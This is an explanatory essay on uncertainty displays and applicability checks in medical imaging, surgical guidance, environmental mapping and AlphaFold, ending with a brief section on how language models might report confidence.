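### Whether the uncertainty map follows the error

In *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated?*, Luo, Frisken and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption behind such maps that places with high uncertainty also have large errors. Their software found matching landmarks in ultrasound scans taken before and during surgery, measured how far each had moved, and estimated movement everywhere else with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for filling in values between known points.

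With a single landmark that has moved by a distance *d*, the estimated movement at a point *r* millimetres away is

*d* × exp(−*r*²/*a*),

and the variance of that estimate is

1 − exp(−2*r*²/*a*),

where *a* sets how quickly a landmark's influence fades, and 1 is the variance far from any landmark. If *a* is 400, the variance 10 mm away is 0.39. The movement *d* does not appear in the second formula, so as long as *a* is fixed, the map looks the same whether the landmark moved 2 mm or 12 mm. It shows how far each place is from a landmark, and contains no information about how violently the brain has deformed there.

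Luo and colleagues compared the uncertainty map with the true errors in 23 pairs of scans from two collections. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for hand-marked landmarks and 0.40 for software-detected ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. If uncertainty and error both follow bell curves, the more uncertain of two points would have the larger error about 60% of the time for hand-marked landmarks and 64% for software-detected ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that the map might not be fit for practical use.

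A weak correlation between the uncertainty map and the errors doesn't prove that the map is wrong, because even a perfectly accurate map would correlate poorly with the errors if uncertainty were nearly the same everywhere. Checking the map's coverage would be a more direct test.

The map may be more useful for choosing where to measure. *A Feature-Driven Active Framework for Ultrasound-Based Brain Shift Compensation* (2018) describes a method that lets users add landmarks by hand where the map shows high uncertainty. This use fits what the variance measures, but the displayed uncertainty will fall around any new landmark, even a misplaced one.

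### What surgeons wanted to see

Geshvadi, Dorent and colleagues built UVisExplore, a program for comparing ways to display registration uncertainty, and a game to test those displays (*Optimizing registration uncertainty visualization to support intraoperative decision-making during brain tumor resection*). Players decide whether to carve out tumour at particular places on a scan that brain shift has made unreliable. *Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization through a game in 3D slicer*, by Geshvadi and Frisken, explains the rules. Players can see the true tumour and their score during training but not during the challenge, when they also can't undo a move. They play a case without the uncertainty display, then the same case with it.

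Six clinicians and three computer scientists took part. The surgeons preferred displays that focus on the area around the surgical probe and wanted the uncertainty as a number in millimetres. Both preferences make sense, since the next cut will be at the probe and surgeons think about distances to vessels and nerves. But these preferences don't show whether the display improves decisions. The game could measure that, but the display always comes second, so practice could explain any gain, as in the Lund radiotherapy study.

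Peterse designed a similar display for nerve tracts. A distance meter shows how far the pointer is from a tract, with separate zones for the more and less certain parts of the tract. Part of the tract's surface appears only when the pointer is close, which keeps the screen clear the rest of the time. One neurosurgeon tried the display on a model head.

The system in *Navigated hepatic tumor resection using intraoperative ultrasound imaging* already shows liver surgeons the shortest distance from their instrument to the tumour's border. A single distance can make the system seem more precise than it is. If the screen reads 8 mm and the error has a standard deviation of 3 mm, there is about a 5% chance that the true distance is below 3 mm. The screen could show "8 mm, possibly as little as 3" in only slightly more space.

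### What surgeons do with a doubtful margin

Peterse writes that when surgeons have to work very close to a critical nerve tract, they keep the patient awake and stimulate the brain electrically to get a new measurement of where the tract is. Otherwise they leave a safety margin around it and accept that some tumour may stay behind.

*Fiber tracking uncertainty visualization for neurosurgery* (Siddiqui, 2025) tested whether a display changes that choice. Fibre tracking estimates the routes of nerve tracts from the way water spreads through brain tissue on an MRI scan. Repeating the calculation on resampled data gives many possible versions of each fibre. The display showed the most central version in red and others in orange. At the 25% setting it drew the quarter of them closest to the central version, and at 100% it drew them all.

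Fifteen Dutch neurosurgeons looked at four patients with tumours near the corticospinal tract, which carries the signals for movement. Each surgeon saw every patient at two of four uncertainty settings (none, 25%, 75% and 100%), then said whether they would recommend monitoring the patient's nerve function during the operation. Monitoring is safer but more invasive and expensive.

More surgeons chose monitoring as the display showed more of the possible fibres. For two of the patients, every surgeon who saw the 75% or 100% setting chose monitoring. But one surgeon recommended it every time, and for one patient three surgeons chose it at the narrower setting but not at the wider one. When the display widened for the same surgeon and patient, the surgeon's confidence stayed the same in 38 of 60 comparisons, rose in 18 and fell in 4.

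Siddiqui, Brouwers and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Effect of White Matter Uncertainty Visualization in Neurosurgical Decision-Making* that these results emphasize the importance of showing uncertainty. The results show that the display affects decisions, but not that it improves them, because nobody knew which patients needed monitoring. A more awkward problem is that whoever chooses the default setting would influence how many patients have monitoring. For any one patient, the 25%, 75% and 100% settings all came from the same scan and calculation, and differed only in how much of the tract's uncertainty they showed.

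Siddiqui notes that the surgeons may simply have reacted to seeing more lines near the tumour, and the few written comments were mostly about the distance between tumour and fibres. Reacting to distance is reasonable if the outer fibres are plausible positions for the tract. But the outermost fibre at the 100% setting also depends on how many times the software repeats the calculation, since more repeats usually produce a more extreme fibre. A 95% setting would be more stable. A better experiment would compare patients whose tracts differ in uncertainty, with the same number of lines drawn for each.

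During head and neck cancer surgery, a pathologist may find cancer at the edge of the tissue just removed and describe its location in words, such as "anterior-inferior". The surgeon then has to find the matching place in the wound. Yang, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *Marker-free deformable registration and fusion for augmented reality-guided positive margin localization*, warn that surgeons who are unsure of the place may widen the second cut and take healthy tissue. They cite a study in which only 29% of second cuts contained more cancer or severe precancerous change. Some of the other 71% probably missed the right place, but in some patients there may have been nothing left to find.

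Yang and colleagues had five surgeons and residents try to find specified places on cadavers. The average error was 21.4 mm with a verbal description, 16.1 mm when they could also examine the removed tissue, and 6.2 mm when a headset projected a green sphere onto the wound. A circle with a radius of 21.4 mm has about 12 times the area of one with a radius of 6.2 mm, so the headset could spare a good deal of tissue. An error of about 6 mm still matters in a face, and a small, sharp sphere doesn't show it. A ring around the sphere, sized from measured errors, would help the surgeon decide how much wider to cut.

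### Guiding a drill or a needle

Tool-guidance experiments can measure accuracy directly because the researchers know where the target is. Geshvadi describes an early one, which Simpson and colleagues published in 2006. Participants had to reach a target in a task modelled on removing a small tumour from deep inside a bone. When they could see the spread of paths that the instrument might be following, they needed significantly fewer attempts to find the target.

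*Visualization of Tracking Uncertainty in AR-based Surgical Guidance* (Acherki, Nigay and colleagues, 2026) tested four displays of tracking error in a drilling task: a cone, a circle, a gauge and a colour. The participants were 24 lay people and, in a separate part of the study, 4 surgeons. Showing the uncertainty improved accuracy by 24% but increased the time taken by 76%. Users liked the cone and the circle best, perhaps because both show the error as a size in space.

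Whether the added accuracy is worth the extra time depends on the task. Working 76% longer would add about 23 seconds to a 30-second hole, which hardly matters if the surgeon drills two holes beside the spinal cord, but it would add an hour and a half to two hours of cutting. People also tend to be more accurate when they go slowly, so the display may have helped partly by making them careful. A comparison group told to take 76% longer without the display would show how much of the gain came from the information.

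Users also trusted the system more when it displayed its own error, which is good if the displayed error is accurate. An experiment in which the cone is sometimes too narrow would test whether users notice.

#### A colour that felt helpful

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion*, studied three visual cues for guiding a needle, none of which showed uncertainty. The cues were a cutaway window into the body, a line showing the needle's direction, and colours that changed with distance. Wearing a headset, 19 novices and 7 people with clinical training aimed a biopsy needle at hidden targets in a gel model of the pelvis. Each person made 24 attempts, three with each combination of cues.

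Novices rated the colours as helpful and said they made the task easier, but their final error was about 14% larger with the colours on (95% confidence interval 3% to 26%). The direction line reduced their error by about 13%. Among the trained participants, no cue changed accuracy significantly, although colour made them about 13% faster. With only seven trained participants, the study could easily have missed an effect on accuracy like the one in novices.

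Some participants said that the green target reassured them that they had finished. Zou and colleagues suggest that the bright colour drew attention away from smaller signs of error. Their colour formula points to a simpler explanation. The target changes from yellow to green as the needle approaches, and the share of yellow left is

(distance / 100 mm)²,

if the 100 mm limit they give for the surrounding surfaces also applies to the target. At 30 mm the target is already 91% green, and at 10 mm it is 99% green. The colour changes quickly when the needle is far away and hardly at all over the last centimetre, where novices needed the most help. They may have stopped early because the target already looked finished. A scale that kept most of its colour change for the last 10 mm might have worked much better.

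The same mistake is easy to make in an uncertainty display. If the colours run from 0 to 20 mm of registration error, a surgeon may be unable to tell 2 mm from 4 mm, although the decision to cut could depend on that difference. As with the radiotherapy mock-ups, asking users which display they like would not reveal the problem.

### Green and red zones in gallbladder surgery

To remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery, a surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct, and leave the main duct intact. The two ducts can look alike, especially in inflamed tissue. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries in which the main cause was a visual illusion in 97% of cases and poor technical skill in very few.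 Many of these surgeons must have felt sure they were cutting the right duct, which is when a warning would be most valuable but also easiest to dismiss.

GoNoGoNet is an AI model that marks zones on live surgical video. Syfrah, a site that lists clinical trials, describes a green overlay where it is safe to dissect ("Go") and a red one where it is not ("No-Go"). Cosma and colleagues report F1 scores for how closely these zones matched those the experts marked.

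| | Original data | External data |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score, Go zone | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| F1 score, No-Go zone | 0.83 | 0.80 |

On the external data, the model found only 52% of the Go zone. Its F1 score was 0.58, so if both figures come from the same pixel counts, about a third of the area it marked green lay outside the experts' Go zone. Wrongly marking tissue green could encourage a dangerous cut, whereas failing to mark safe tissue slows the surgeon down.

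The model's overall accuracy on the same data was 92%, but accuracy can be high even when a model misses much of the Go zone. Suppose the zone fills 10% of the picture. A model that finds 52% of it, and is wrong about a third of the time when it marks green, gets about 92% of all pixels right, compared with 90% for a model that marks nothing.

#### Eleven operations that went wrong

Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023), in *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, ran GoNoGoNet on videos of 11 operations in which the surgeon had injured a bile duct, and of 11 safe operations, as judged by experts, on inflamed gallbladders. The share of instrument contacts outside the Go zone was 34 percentage points higher in the operations with an injury, so the model's zones are related to safe surgery.

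The injuring actions themselves were less clear-cut, with four in the No-Go zone, two in the Go zone and five in neither. Whether the display would have warned the surgeon depends on how surgeons interpret unmarked tissue. Surgeons who read it as "safe unless red" would have had a warning in 4 of the 11 operations, while those who read it as "stop unless green" would have had a reason to stop in 9. Both figures are rough because there were so few operations. The first is compatible with a true rate between 11% and 69%, and the second with one between 48% and 98%.

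Under the stricter reading, surgeons would also have to stop whenever they touch unmarked tissue in a safe operation. If that happens every few seconds, they will ignore the rule or switch the display off. A hospital would need to count those stops before adopting the rule.

People without instructions may well choose the less safe reading. Viewers of hurricane maps tended to treat places outside the drawn line as safe, and a red zone on a video has the same kind of edge. Tissue can also be unmarked because it is part of the liver that is irrelevant to the dissection, because the model scores Go and No-Go about equally, or because smoke or blood covers the view. A surgeon should treat these cases differently, so the display should distinguish them, for example by putting grey stripes over tissue that the model can't classify and leaving only irrelevant areas plain.

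#### What the threshold changes

The software marks tissue green if the tissue's Go probability passes a threshold. The five unmarked injuries come from an analysis in which Khalid and colleagues raised that threshold to its maximum. The invented example below shows the effect of raising it, with the threshold for red fixed at 0.5.

| Tissue | Go probability | No-Go probability | Go threshold 0.5 | Go threshold 0.9 |
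|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.02 | Green | Green |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | Green | Unmarked |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | Unmarked | Unmarked |
| D | 0.05 | 0.80 | Red | Red |

Raising the Go threshold removes green marking from doubtful areas but doesn't mark any of them red. Tissue B goes from green to unmarked, so it looks the same as tissue C. Some of the five unmarked injuries may have been green at a lower threshold. The two injuries that stayed green at the highest threshold are more worrying, because no stricter threshold would have removed the green.

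To get more warnings, the developers would have to lower the No-Go threshold. At 0.25, tissue C would turn red. False alarms would also increase, and they can become very common in a system that rarely misses. Cosma and colleagues describe a detector that found the main bile duct in 465 of the 468 clips that showed it, but also reported it in 25 of the 31 clips that did not.

The rule for setting a margin from the harm of each error also applies here. If cutting dangerous tissue does 99 times as much harm as needlessly avoiding safe tissue, the software should mark tissue green only where the probability that it is safe is above 99/(99 + 1), or 99%. A ratio that high is plausible, because a bile duct injury can mean repeated operations and lasting illness. But the model's probability would have to be calibrated at that level. It is also only the probability that experts would have marked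 the tissue as safe, and neither the experts nor the model can detect a duct hidden under fat or scar tissue from video.

### Evidence about injuries

Studies on recorded videos suggest that such displays can improve surgeons' answers. In a randomised pilot that Cosma and colleagues describe, marking an alert zone raised the share of correctly chosen safe places to cut from 58% to 90%. In another experiment, overlays of the anatomy changed 26.9% of surgeons' responses. Reviewers judged 70% of those changes, or 19% of all responses, to be safer, while another 8% of responses changed without becoming safer. Surgeons watching a video have more time to consider an overlay than they would during an operation, and their answers can't harm a patient.

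Cosma and colleagues searched the literature up to mid-August 2026 and found no study in which AI reduced bile duct injuries or improved any other outcome for patients. Of the 39 reports they examined in detail, 24 tested AI only on recorded or internal data. Many studies also excluded operations with bleeding, scarring or severe inflammation, where surgeons most need help.

A randomised trial in Toronto (NCT07186803) is designed to test GoNoGoNet in the operating room. University Health Network's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes a plan for 10 surgeons or fellows to perform five operations each, with or without AI. Tundra Space's *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* gives a start date of September 2025 and a planned completion date of 30 July 2026. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

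The trial's main outcome is how often surgeons achieve the critical view of safety, which requires clearing the tissue around the ducts until only two structures can be seen entering the gallbladder. Experts who don't know which group a surgeon was in will judge from the recordings whether the view was achieved. Surgeons in the AI group also get written feedback on the critical view from a second model, DeepCVS, so an improvement could come from either model. These surgeons can turn the AI off at any time, and it would be useful to know how often they do.

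The trial assigns surgeons, not patients, to the two groups. If two or three of the most careful surgeons are in the same group, their care could look like an effect of the AI. The trial is also too small, at 50 operations, to show whether AI prevents injuries. Major bile duct injuries occur in roughly 0.15% to 0.36% of these operations, so most trials of this size would have none. Showing that AI had halved a rate of 0.3% would take about 16,000 patients in each group, and more if surgeons were again assigned instead of patients.

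## Marking where a model should not be relied on

An uncertainty map can be wrong, especially on a scan unlike the model's training data. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) reports tests of a lung tumour model on chest scans of people with blood clots in the lungs and on scans of the abdomen. A hospital's image archive can send such scans to a lung model by mistake. The model usually drew a tumour anyway, with high confidence. On real lung cancers, the uncertainty map was bright mainly along the tumour's edge. On the unsuitable scans, the bright areas were sometimes spread out or in the wrong place, but sometimes they followed the edge of the drawn tumour just as closely. A reader might then have questioned the position of the edge without questioning whether there was a tumour at all.

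"This part is uncertain" and "the uncertainty estimate does not apply here" are different warnings. If a voxel has a calibrated tumour probability of 0.6, a planner can weigh the risk. If the estimate does not apply there, the true chance of tumour could be 60% or 10%, and a reported probability of 0.99 would be no more trustworthy. *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations* (Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson, 2026) draws this distinction for models that predict the properties of molecules. An uncertainty estimate is still reliable if it rises as predictions get worse, but not once it stops matching the errors.

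Comparing several predictions does not always reveal that a case lies beyond the training data. A random forest averages many decision trees, and each tree predicts by averaging the training cases at the end of one of its branches. Suppose the warmest training site has a mean temperature of 20 °C. Every tree will put two otherwise identical sites at 25 °C and 40 °C in the same branch, so the trees disagree equally about both. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, show that the spread among the trees can stay constant however far a case lies beyond the training data.

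### The area of applicability

To make an environmental map, researchers measure something like soil carbon at a limited number of sites, train a model to predict it from variables such as temperature and rainfall, and use the model to fill in everywhere else. Meyer and Pebesma proposed checking which parts of the map fall within the model's "area of applicability", where its measured error should hold on average. Whether a place falls within this area depends on how much its conditions differ from those at the training sites, not on its distance from them.

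The method divides each difference by the variable's standard deviation across the training sites, *s*, which makes degrees and millimetres comparable. It then multiplies by the variable's importance in the model, *w*, so that variables the model hardly uses count for little. With two variables, the distance between a new place and a training site is

distance = √[(*w*₁ × difference₁ / *s*₁)² + (*w*₂ × difference₂ / *s*₂)²].

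The dissimilarity index is the distance to the most similar training site, divided by the average distance between all pairs of training sites.

In an invented example, temperature has a standard deviation of 4 °C and an importance of 3, and rainfall has a standard deviation of 200 mm and an importance of 1. A new place is 4 °C warmer and 100 mm wetter than the most similar training site. The temperature term is 3 × 4/4 = 3 and the rainfall term is 1 × 100/200 = 0.5, so the distance is √(9 + 0.25), or 3.04. If the training sites are 3.8 apart on average, the index is 3.04/3.8 = 0.80.

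The cut-off comes from cross-validation, in which developers split the training sites into groups and test the model on each group after training it on the others. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index for each training site using only sites outside its group, to measure how unfamiliar the test sites were when the developers measured the model's error. The cut-off is the largest of these values after removing outliers, defined as those more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. If the lower and upper quartiles are 0.20 and 0.36, the limit is 0.36 + 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.60, and the new place is outside it. A place with the same temperature as a training site but 400 mm more rain would have an index of 2/3.8 = 0.53 and be inside, because this model relies less on rainfall.

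Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated maps of Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. On one map, with 50 training sites and values between 0 and 1, cross-validation estimated a typical error of 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.44 outside it. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the true error, while the spread among the forest's 500 trees followed a very different pattern.

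The same training data can give different areas depending on how the test data are chosen. In another simulation, where the sites were tightly clustered, dividing them into random groups put near-identical neighbours in both training and test data. This gave an error of 0.019 but a small area. Leaving out whole clusters gave an error of 0.036 and a much larger area. Both are legitimate, so a map should show which error goes with its boundary. The cut-off rule is also partly a convention. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), a preprint of the same work, used the 95th percentile of the training values, which put the limit at 0.59 instead of 0.64 on the 50-site map.

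### Whether distance tracks error

A model's predictions can be right for places unlike its training data and wrong for places that resemble it. For example, if past drainage affects soil carbon and the model has no data on drainage, a drained field will look just like its undrained neighbours. The distances also depend on choices that do not affect the predictions. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm can move places across the boundary while leaving a random forest's predictions unchanged.

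Meyer and Pebesma accept these points. They call the area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee of them, and treat the model's success outside it as unknown. Their reply is reasonable, but the boundary is worth drawing only if errors are usually larger beyond it.

Two recent simulations suggest that predictions are less reliable outside the area. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 sites in Europe. When the sites were placed randomly, excluding the 10% of the map outside the area cut the true error from 0.10 to 0.044. When they were clustered, excluding 4% cut it from 0.11 to 0.078. These figures imply that the excluded parts held over 80% of the total squared error in the first map and about half in the second. In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental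 modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) simulated forest biomass in the Amazon basin and found that cross-validation estimated the true error better when they counted only predictions inside the area. Meyer is an author of both papers. Simulated values also follow from the predictors more neatly than real ones do.

Schumacher and colleagues also found a weakness in using only the most similar training site. A place close to one isolated site gets the same index as a place equally close to a dense group. They therefore counted how many training sites lay within the cut-off distance. This count predicted the true errors better (R² of 0.74 and 0.71 in the two simulations) than the index did (0.57 and 0.40). When they mapped plant species in South America, the western Amazon appeared similar to the training data by distance but had few similar training sites.

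Real data give some support for using distance from the training data to mark unreliable predictions. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) reports that the worst tenth of its predictions accounted for 39.7% of the total error. Those samples were on average 0.83 standard deviations further from the training data than the rest. If the distances are normally distributed, a sample from the worst tenth would be further away than one of the others about 72% of the time, which is better than chance, but the two groups would still overlap considerably.

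Hosni and colleagues tested whether uncertainty estimates fail outside the boundary. They classed a molecule as outside if its average distance to its three nearest training molecules was unusually large. On 21 public data sets, they built conformal ranges that should contain the true value at least 68% of the time. Coverage was lower outside the boundary than inside in about three-quarters of cases. Even inside, average coverage was below 68% on every data set, though several came close. On one company's data, coverage passed 68% in two of four test periods inside the boundary and in none outside it. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, sometimes because few molecules fell outside.

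The kind of unfamiliarity matters as well. Fooladi (2025) compared models on familiar and unfamiliar molecules. The models that did best on familiar molecules also tended to do best on unfamiliar ones with different core structures (a correlation of about 0.9). The correlation was only about 0.4 when the unfamiliar molecules came from separate clusters of similar molecules.

For scans, a distance based on the whole image can be a poor guide to whether a model's outline is reliable. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, tried to rank prostate outlines from best to worst within each of five hospitals. A whole-image distance scored 7.3, where 0 is a perfect ranking and higher is worse, because it mostly captured how each hospital's scans looked. Measuring features around the outline scored 3.0,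 and using only the outline's shape scored 2.8. These scores are imprecise because the five hospitals had only 86 patients in total. Görgen, Heilig and colleagues (2026), in *Area of Applicability for Deep Learning*, still describe extending the area of applicability method to deep networks as an open research challenge.

### AlphaFold's colours and its separate chart

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, has one of the most widely used confidence displays in science. It gives each amino acid in the chain a confidence score from 0 to 100. *Fold or flop* lists the display's colours and reports that AlphaFold's public database holds more than 200 million structures.

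| Score | Colour | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Dark blue | Very high |
| 70–90 | Light blue | High |
| 50–70 | Yellow | Low |
| Below 50 | Orange | Very low |

UCSF RBVI's *AlphaFold Error Estimates* explains that the score estimates how well the distances from one position to its neighbours match those in the true structure. Only neighbours within 15 ångströms (Å) count, which is about ten times the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms.

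The score is local, so it provides little information about how distant parts fit together. Suppose a protein has two rigid parts joined by a flexible hinge, and AlphaFold predicts each part perfectly but gets the angle of the hinge wrong by 30 degrees. A position 40 Å from the hinge is then 2 × 40 × sin 15°, or about 21 Å, from where it should be relative to the other part. The distances within each part are still correct, so nearly the whole protein could correctly be colored dark blue.

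A separate square chart covers this. For every pair of positions, it gives the expected error at one after lining up the predicted and true structures at the other. A much simplified version for the protein with the hinge might look like this.

| | Lined up on part A | Lined up on part B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error in part A | 2 Å | 20 Å |
| Expected error in part B | 20 Å | 2 Å |

A chemist designing a drug for a pocket inside part A can rely on the top left cell. If the drug has to fit between the two parts, the 20 Å figures mean that the predicted gap may not exist. Proteopedia's *AlphaFold pLDDT and expected distance error* describes a real protein with one end that is well defined by itself but whose orientation to the rest is not.

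#### Checking confident regions against experiments

Crystallographers often need an approximate model of a protein to interpret their X-ray data, usually one within about 1.5 Å of the real shape. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a test on 215 structures that probably could not be solved with earlier models. AlphaFold's predictions were good enough for 208 of them. This is strong evidence about overall shape but weaker evidence about local detail, because the method can tolerate local errors, which researchers correct later.

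*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* looked for those local errors by comparing predictions with 102 experimental maps made without reference to any published structure. Where a prediction fits neither the map nor the published structure, it is probably wrong about the protein in that crystal. Some differences may come from the crystal itself, where neighbouring molecules can push a protein out of its usual shape. Even occasional errors matter to a drug designer. If one in ten dark blue positions were misplaced and the errors were independent, the chance that all 15 dark blue positions lining a drug pocket were right would be only about 21%.

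#### How people can misread the colours

EMBL-EBI, the European bioinformatics institute, warns in its training course that high confidence scores for every part of a protein do not imply confidence in how the parts are arranged. The course also explains that AlphaFold2 tends to predict the folded shape of proteins that fold only under certain conditions. A viewer could mistake this for the protein's permanent shape.

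Orange is easy to misread too. The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database's *Insulin gene enhancer protein ISL-1* page notes that regions scoring below 50 may have no fixed structure in isolation, so a low score can be a useful finding about the protein. Other low-scoring regions are nearly right. These expert warnings don't show how many users make each mistake. A test like the hurricane experiments would be easy to run, for example by asking biologists to judge the distance between two dark blue parts with and without the chart.

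AlphaFold 3 gives a confidence score for each atom instead of each amino acid, as Mintlify's *Confidence metrics* describes. The PAE chart now also covers ions, sugars and small molecules such as drugs, according to the molecule viewer UCSF ChimeraX. EMBL-EBI's *PAE a measure of global confidence in AlphaFold predictions* explains that selecting a region of the chart in the public database highlights the matching parts of the structure, which should make the chart easier to use. But both displays still show AlphaFold's confidence in its prediction, and neither has a colour for a protein so unusual that the scores themselves may be unreliable.

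### Blank, hatched or filled with a warning

Meyer and Pebesma recommend showing predictions only inside the area of applicability, and they cover the rest in pink on their own maps. Removing the values is the safest choice when other software will use the map, because errors can spread to maps built from it. Global soil maps, for example, have been used to make maps of soil worms and bacteria. But people may take a blank area to mean that nothing is there, as they may with a faint tint on a tumour map. A distinct colour such as pink avoids this, provided it appears nowhere else on the scale.

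Hatching keeps the prediction visible under a pattern of lines, so an expert can combine the prediction with other evidence, such as a field visit or a second scan. But the lines can cover fine detail in an image. They also disappear when someone exports only the numbers, so developers would need to store the hatched area as a separate layer in the file.

AlphaFold predicts a structure for the whole protein and uses colour to mark the regions where its confidence is low. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* found that some low-scoring regions have realistic, protein-like packing and may be mostly correct, while others are loops, which it calls "barbed wire", that look nothing like a protein. It found 551 human predictions with a long realistic stretch, but experiments covered a significant part of the low-scoring region in only 35 of them. Leaving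 all low-scoring regions blank would hide the realistic ones, but showing them all also displays the barbed wire.

None of these works tested the three treatments on readers, so choosing between them means judging what would happen if someone used a bad value. A biologist who follows up a wrong prediction loses some laboratory time, so filling in the value with a warning is reasonable. Hatching is better for a planner who can get another scan. The value should be missing where software acts on the output automatically.

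### Inside, outside and not assessed

A better output would label each case or region with one of three states. "Inside" means the input resembles the data developers used to measure the error, so the usual confidence display applies. "Outside" means a check ran and found the input too different from that data. "Not assessed" means no valid check ran, perhaps because smoke covered the camera or a rainfall record was missing. Without this third state, software has to treat an unchecked case as either safe or unsafe.

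The detector that Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan built for the lung model examines the area around each tumour the model has drawn and classifies the scan as suitable or not. If the model draws no tumours, the detector has nothing to examine, and the researchers give the scan the highest alarm score. That is cautious, but the label "not assessed" would be more accurate. When the model does draw tumours, the same label suits the rest of the scan, because the detector cannot check there for tumours the model missed.

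*Label tree semantic losses for rich multi-class medical image segmentation* (2025) describes a method that flags any pixel whose highest probability for a known tissue type falls below a threshold. This method would miss the confident false tumours because their probabilities are high.

Each output should also have its own state, rather than the whole system sharing one. For the meningioma scans from Duke, the outline should be marked "inside" and the volume range "outside".

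#### What it costs

Every check also rejects some good answers. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's detector ranked a random scan from the hardest unsuitable groups above a random suitable one at least 93% of the time. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at exactly 93% could catch about 85% of unsuitable scans while rejecting 15% of suitable ones. Among 1,000 scans, 20 of them unsuitable, it would catch 17 and reject 147 suitable ones. That is worthwhile only if missing an unsuitable scan does at least nearly nine times as much harm as a needless manual outline.

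Obvious mismatches can be caught while rejecting far fewer suitable scans. For kidney cancer and healthy abdomens, the figure was above 99%. A detector at 99% would catch 19 of the 20 and reject 49 suitable scans, so the harm ratio would only need to be about 2.6. A hospital could therefore start by screening for scans of the wrong body part.

In a fast-changing field, most cases may fall outside the boundary within which a model can be relied on. In Hosni and colleagues' tests, the share of newer molecules outside the boundary was 2–4% in one collection and 15–39% in a company's projects, but 57–96% in another collection. A tool that gives no answer in 96% of cases is of little use, even if its other answers are sound. Developers can widen the boundary by collecting the missing kinds of data or by accepting a larger stated error.

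People could stop checking anything marked "inside", which would be the containment effect in reverse. The label should therefore include the expected error, for example "inside: about 1 outline in 10 needs correction".

### Intended-use statements

Regulators clear a medical device for an intended use, which the maker describes in words. For a model like the one Joham and colleagues tested, the statement might read "outlines the prostate on MRI scans of adult men, for review by a radiologist". This wording also sets a boundary, which excludes kidney scans and treatment without review. If the maker never tested the model on men with metal hip implants, which can distort the image, the maker should say so in the statement, because a reader may otherwise assume that "adult men" includes them.

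But the same description can cover scans on which the model performs very differently. Joham and colleagues trained their model at one hospital and ran it at five others. The coil in the table is the antenna that picks up the MRI signal, and an endorectal coil sits inside the rectum.

| Hospital or data set | Coil | Magnet strength | Cases | Mean Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUNMC (training) | Surface | 3 T | 30 | 0.93 |
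| HK | Endorectal | 1.5 T | 12 | 0.89 |
| UCL | None | 1.5–3 T | 13 | 0.86 |
| I2CVB | None | 3 T | 19 | 0.68 |
| BMC | Endorectal | 1.5 T | 30 | 0.63 |
| BIDMC | Endorectal | 3 T | 12 | 0.18 |

All six fit the invented statement, although the outlines at BIDMC were useless. Adding the coil and magnet strength would help less than one might expect, because HK and BMC share the same description but scored 0.89 and 0.63. A statement that allowed only surface coils at 3 T would exclude BIDMC, but also HK and UCL, where the outlines were good.

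A statement also can't stop a misrouted scan, because the archive that sends a kidney scan to a lung model does not read the statement. Software can check a scan against some of the statement's wording, since scan files usually record the body part and the scanner settings. For the rest, a hospital has to test the model on a sample of its own patients before using it, and then check each new scan. Joham and colleagues' results suggest using different distances for these two checks. A whole-image distance can detect scans from an unfamiliar source, while a distance based on the outline is better at finding patients whose outlines are wrong.

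## How language models and agents can report the limits of their competence

An intended-use statement suits a medical model because the model does one job. A general language model answers questions, drafts contracts and writes software, and an agent built on it carries out long tasks by running commands and editing files. No short statement covers all these uses, and a written answer has no outline that can be coloured to show uncertainty, so developers must choose what a confidence value refers to. The examples below are invented.

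| What the value covers | Example | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A whole answer | "80% likely to be right" | Use the answer or look elsewhere |
| A phrase | A highlighted date in a paragraph | Check that date |
| A step in a plan | "Step 6 of 20: 90%" | Inspect the result before continuing |
| A type of task | "Right on 38 of 40 contracts like this one" | Decide whether to hand over the task |

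A single confidence value for a whole answer doesn't show which part to check. For a long answer, someone also has to decide what counts as correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood. A biography with 29 true statements and one false one would therefore be an error, although a reader might find most of it useful.

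### Where the value comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model, which Moon (2026) does in three ways in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The first is to ask, after the model answers, for the probability that the answer is correct. The second is to show the answer in a fresh chat, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability the model assigns to each of two lettered options. The third is to ask, before the model answers, whether it knows the answer. The probabilities from the second method must be adjusted against graded answers before they can be treated as the probability that an answer is correct.

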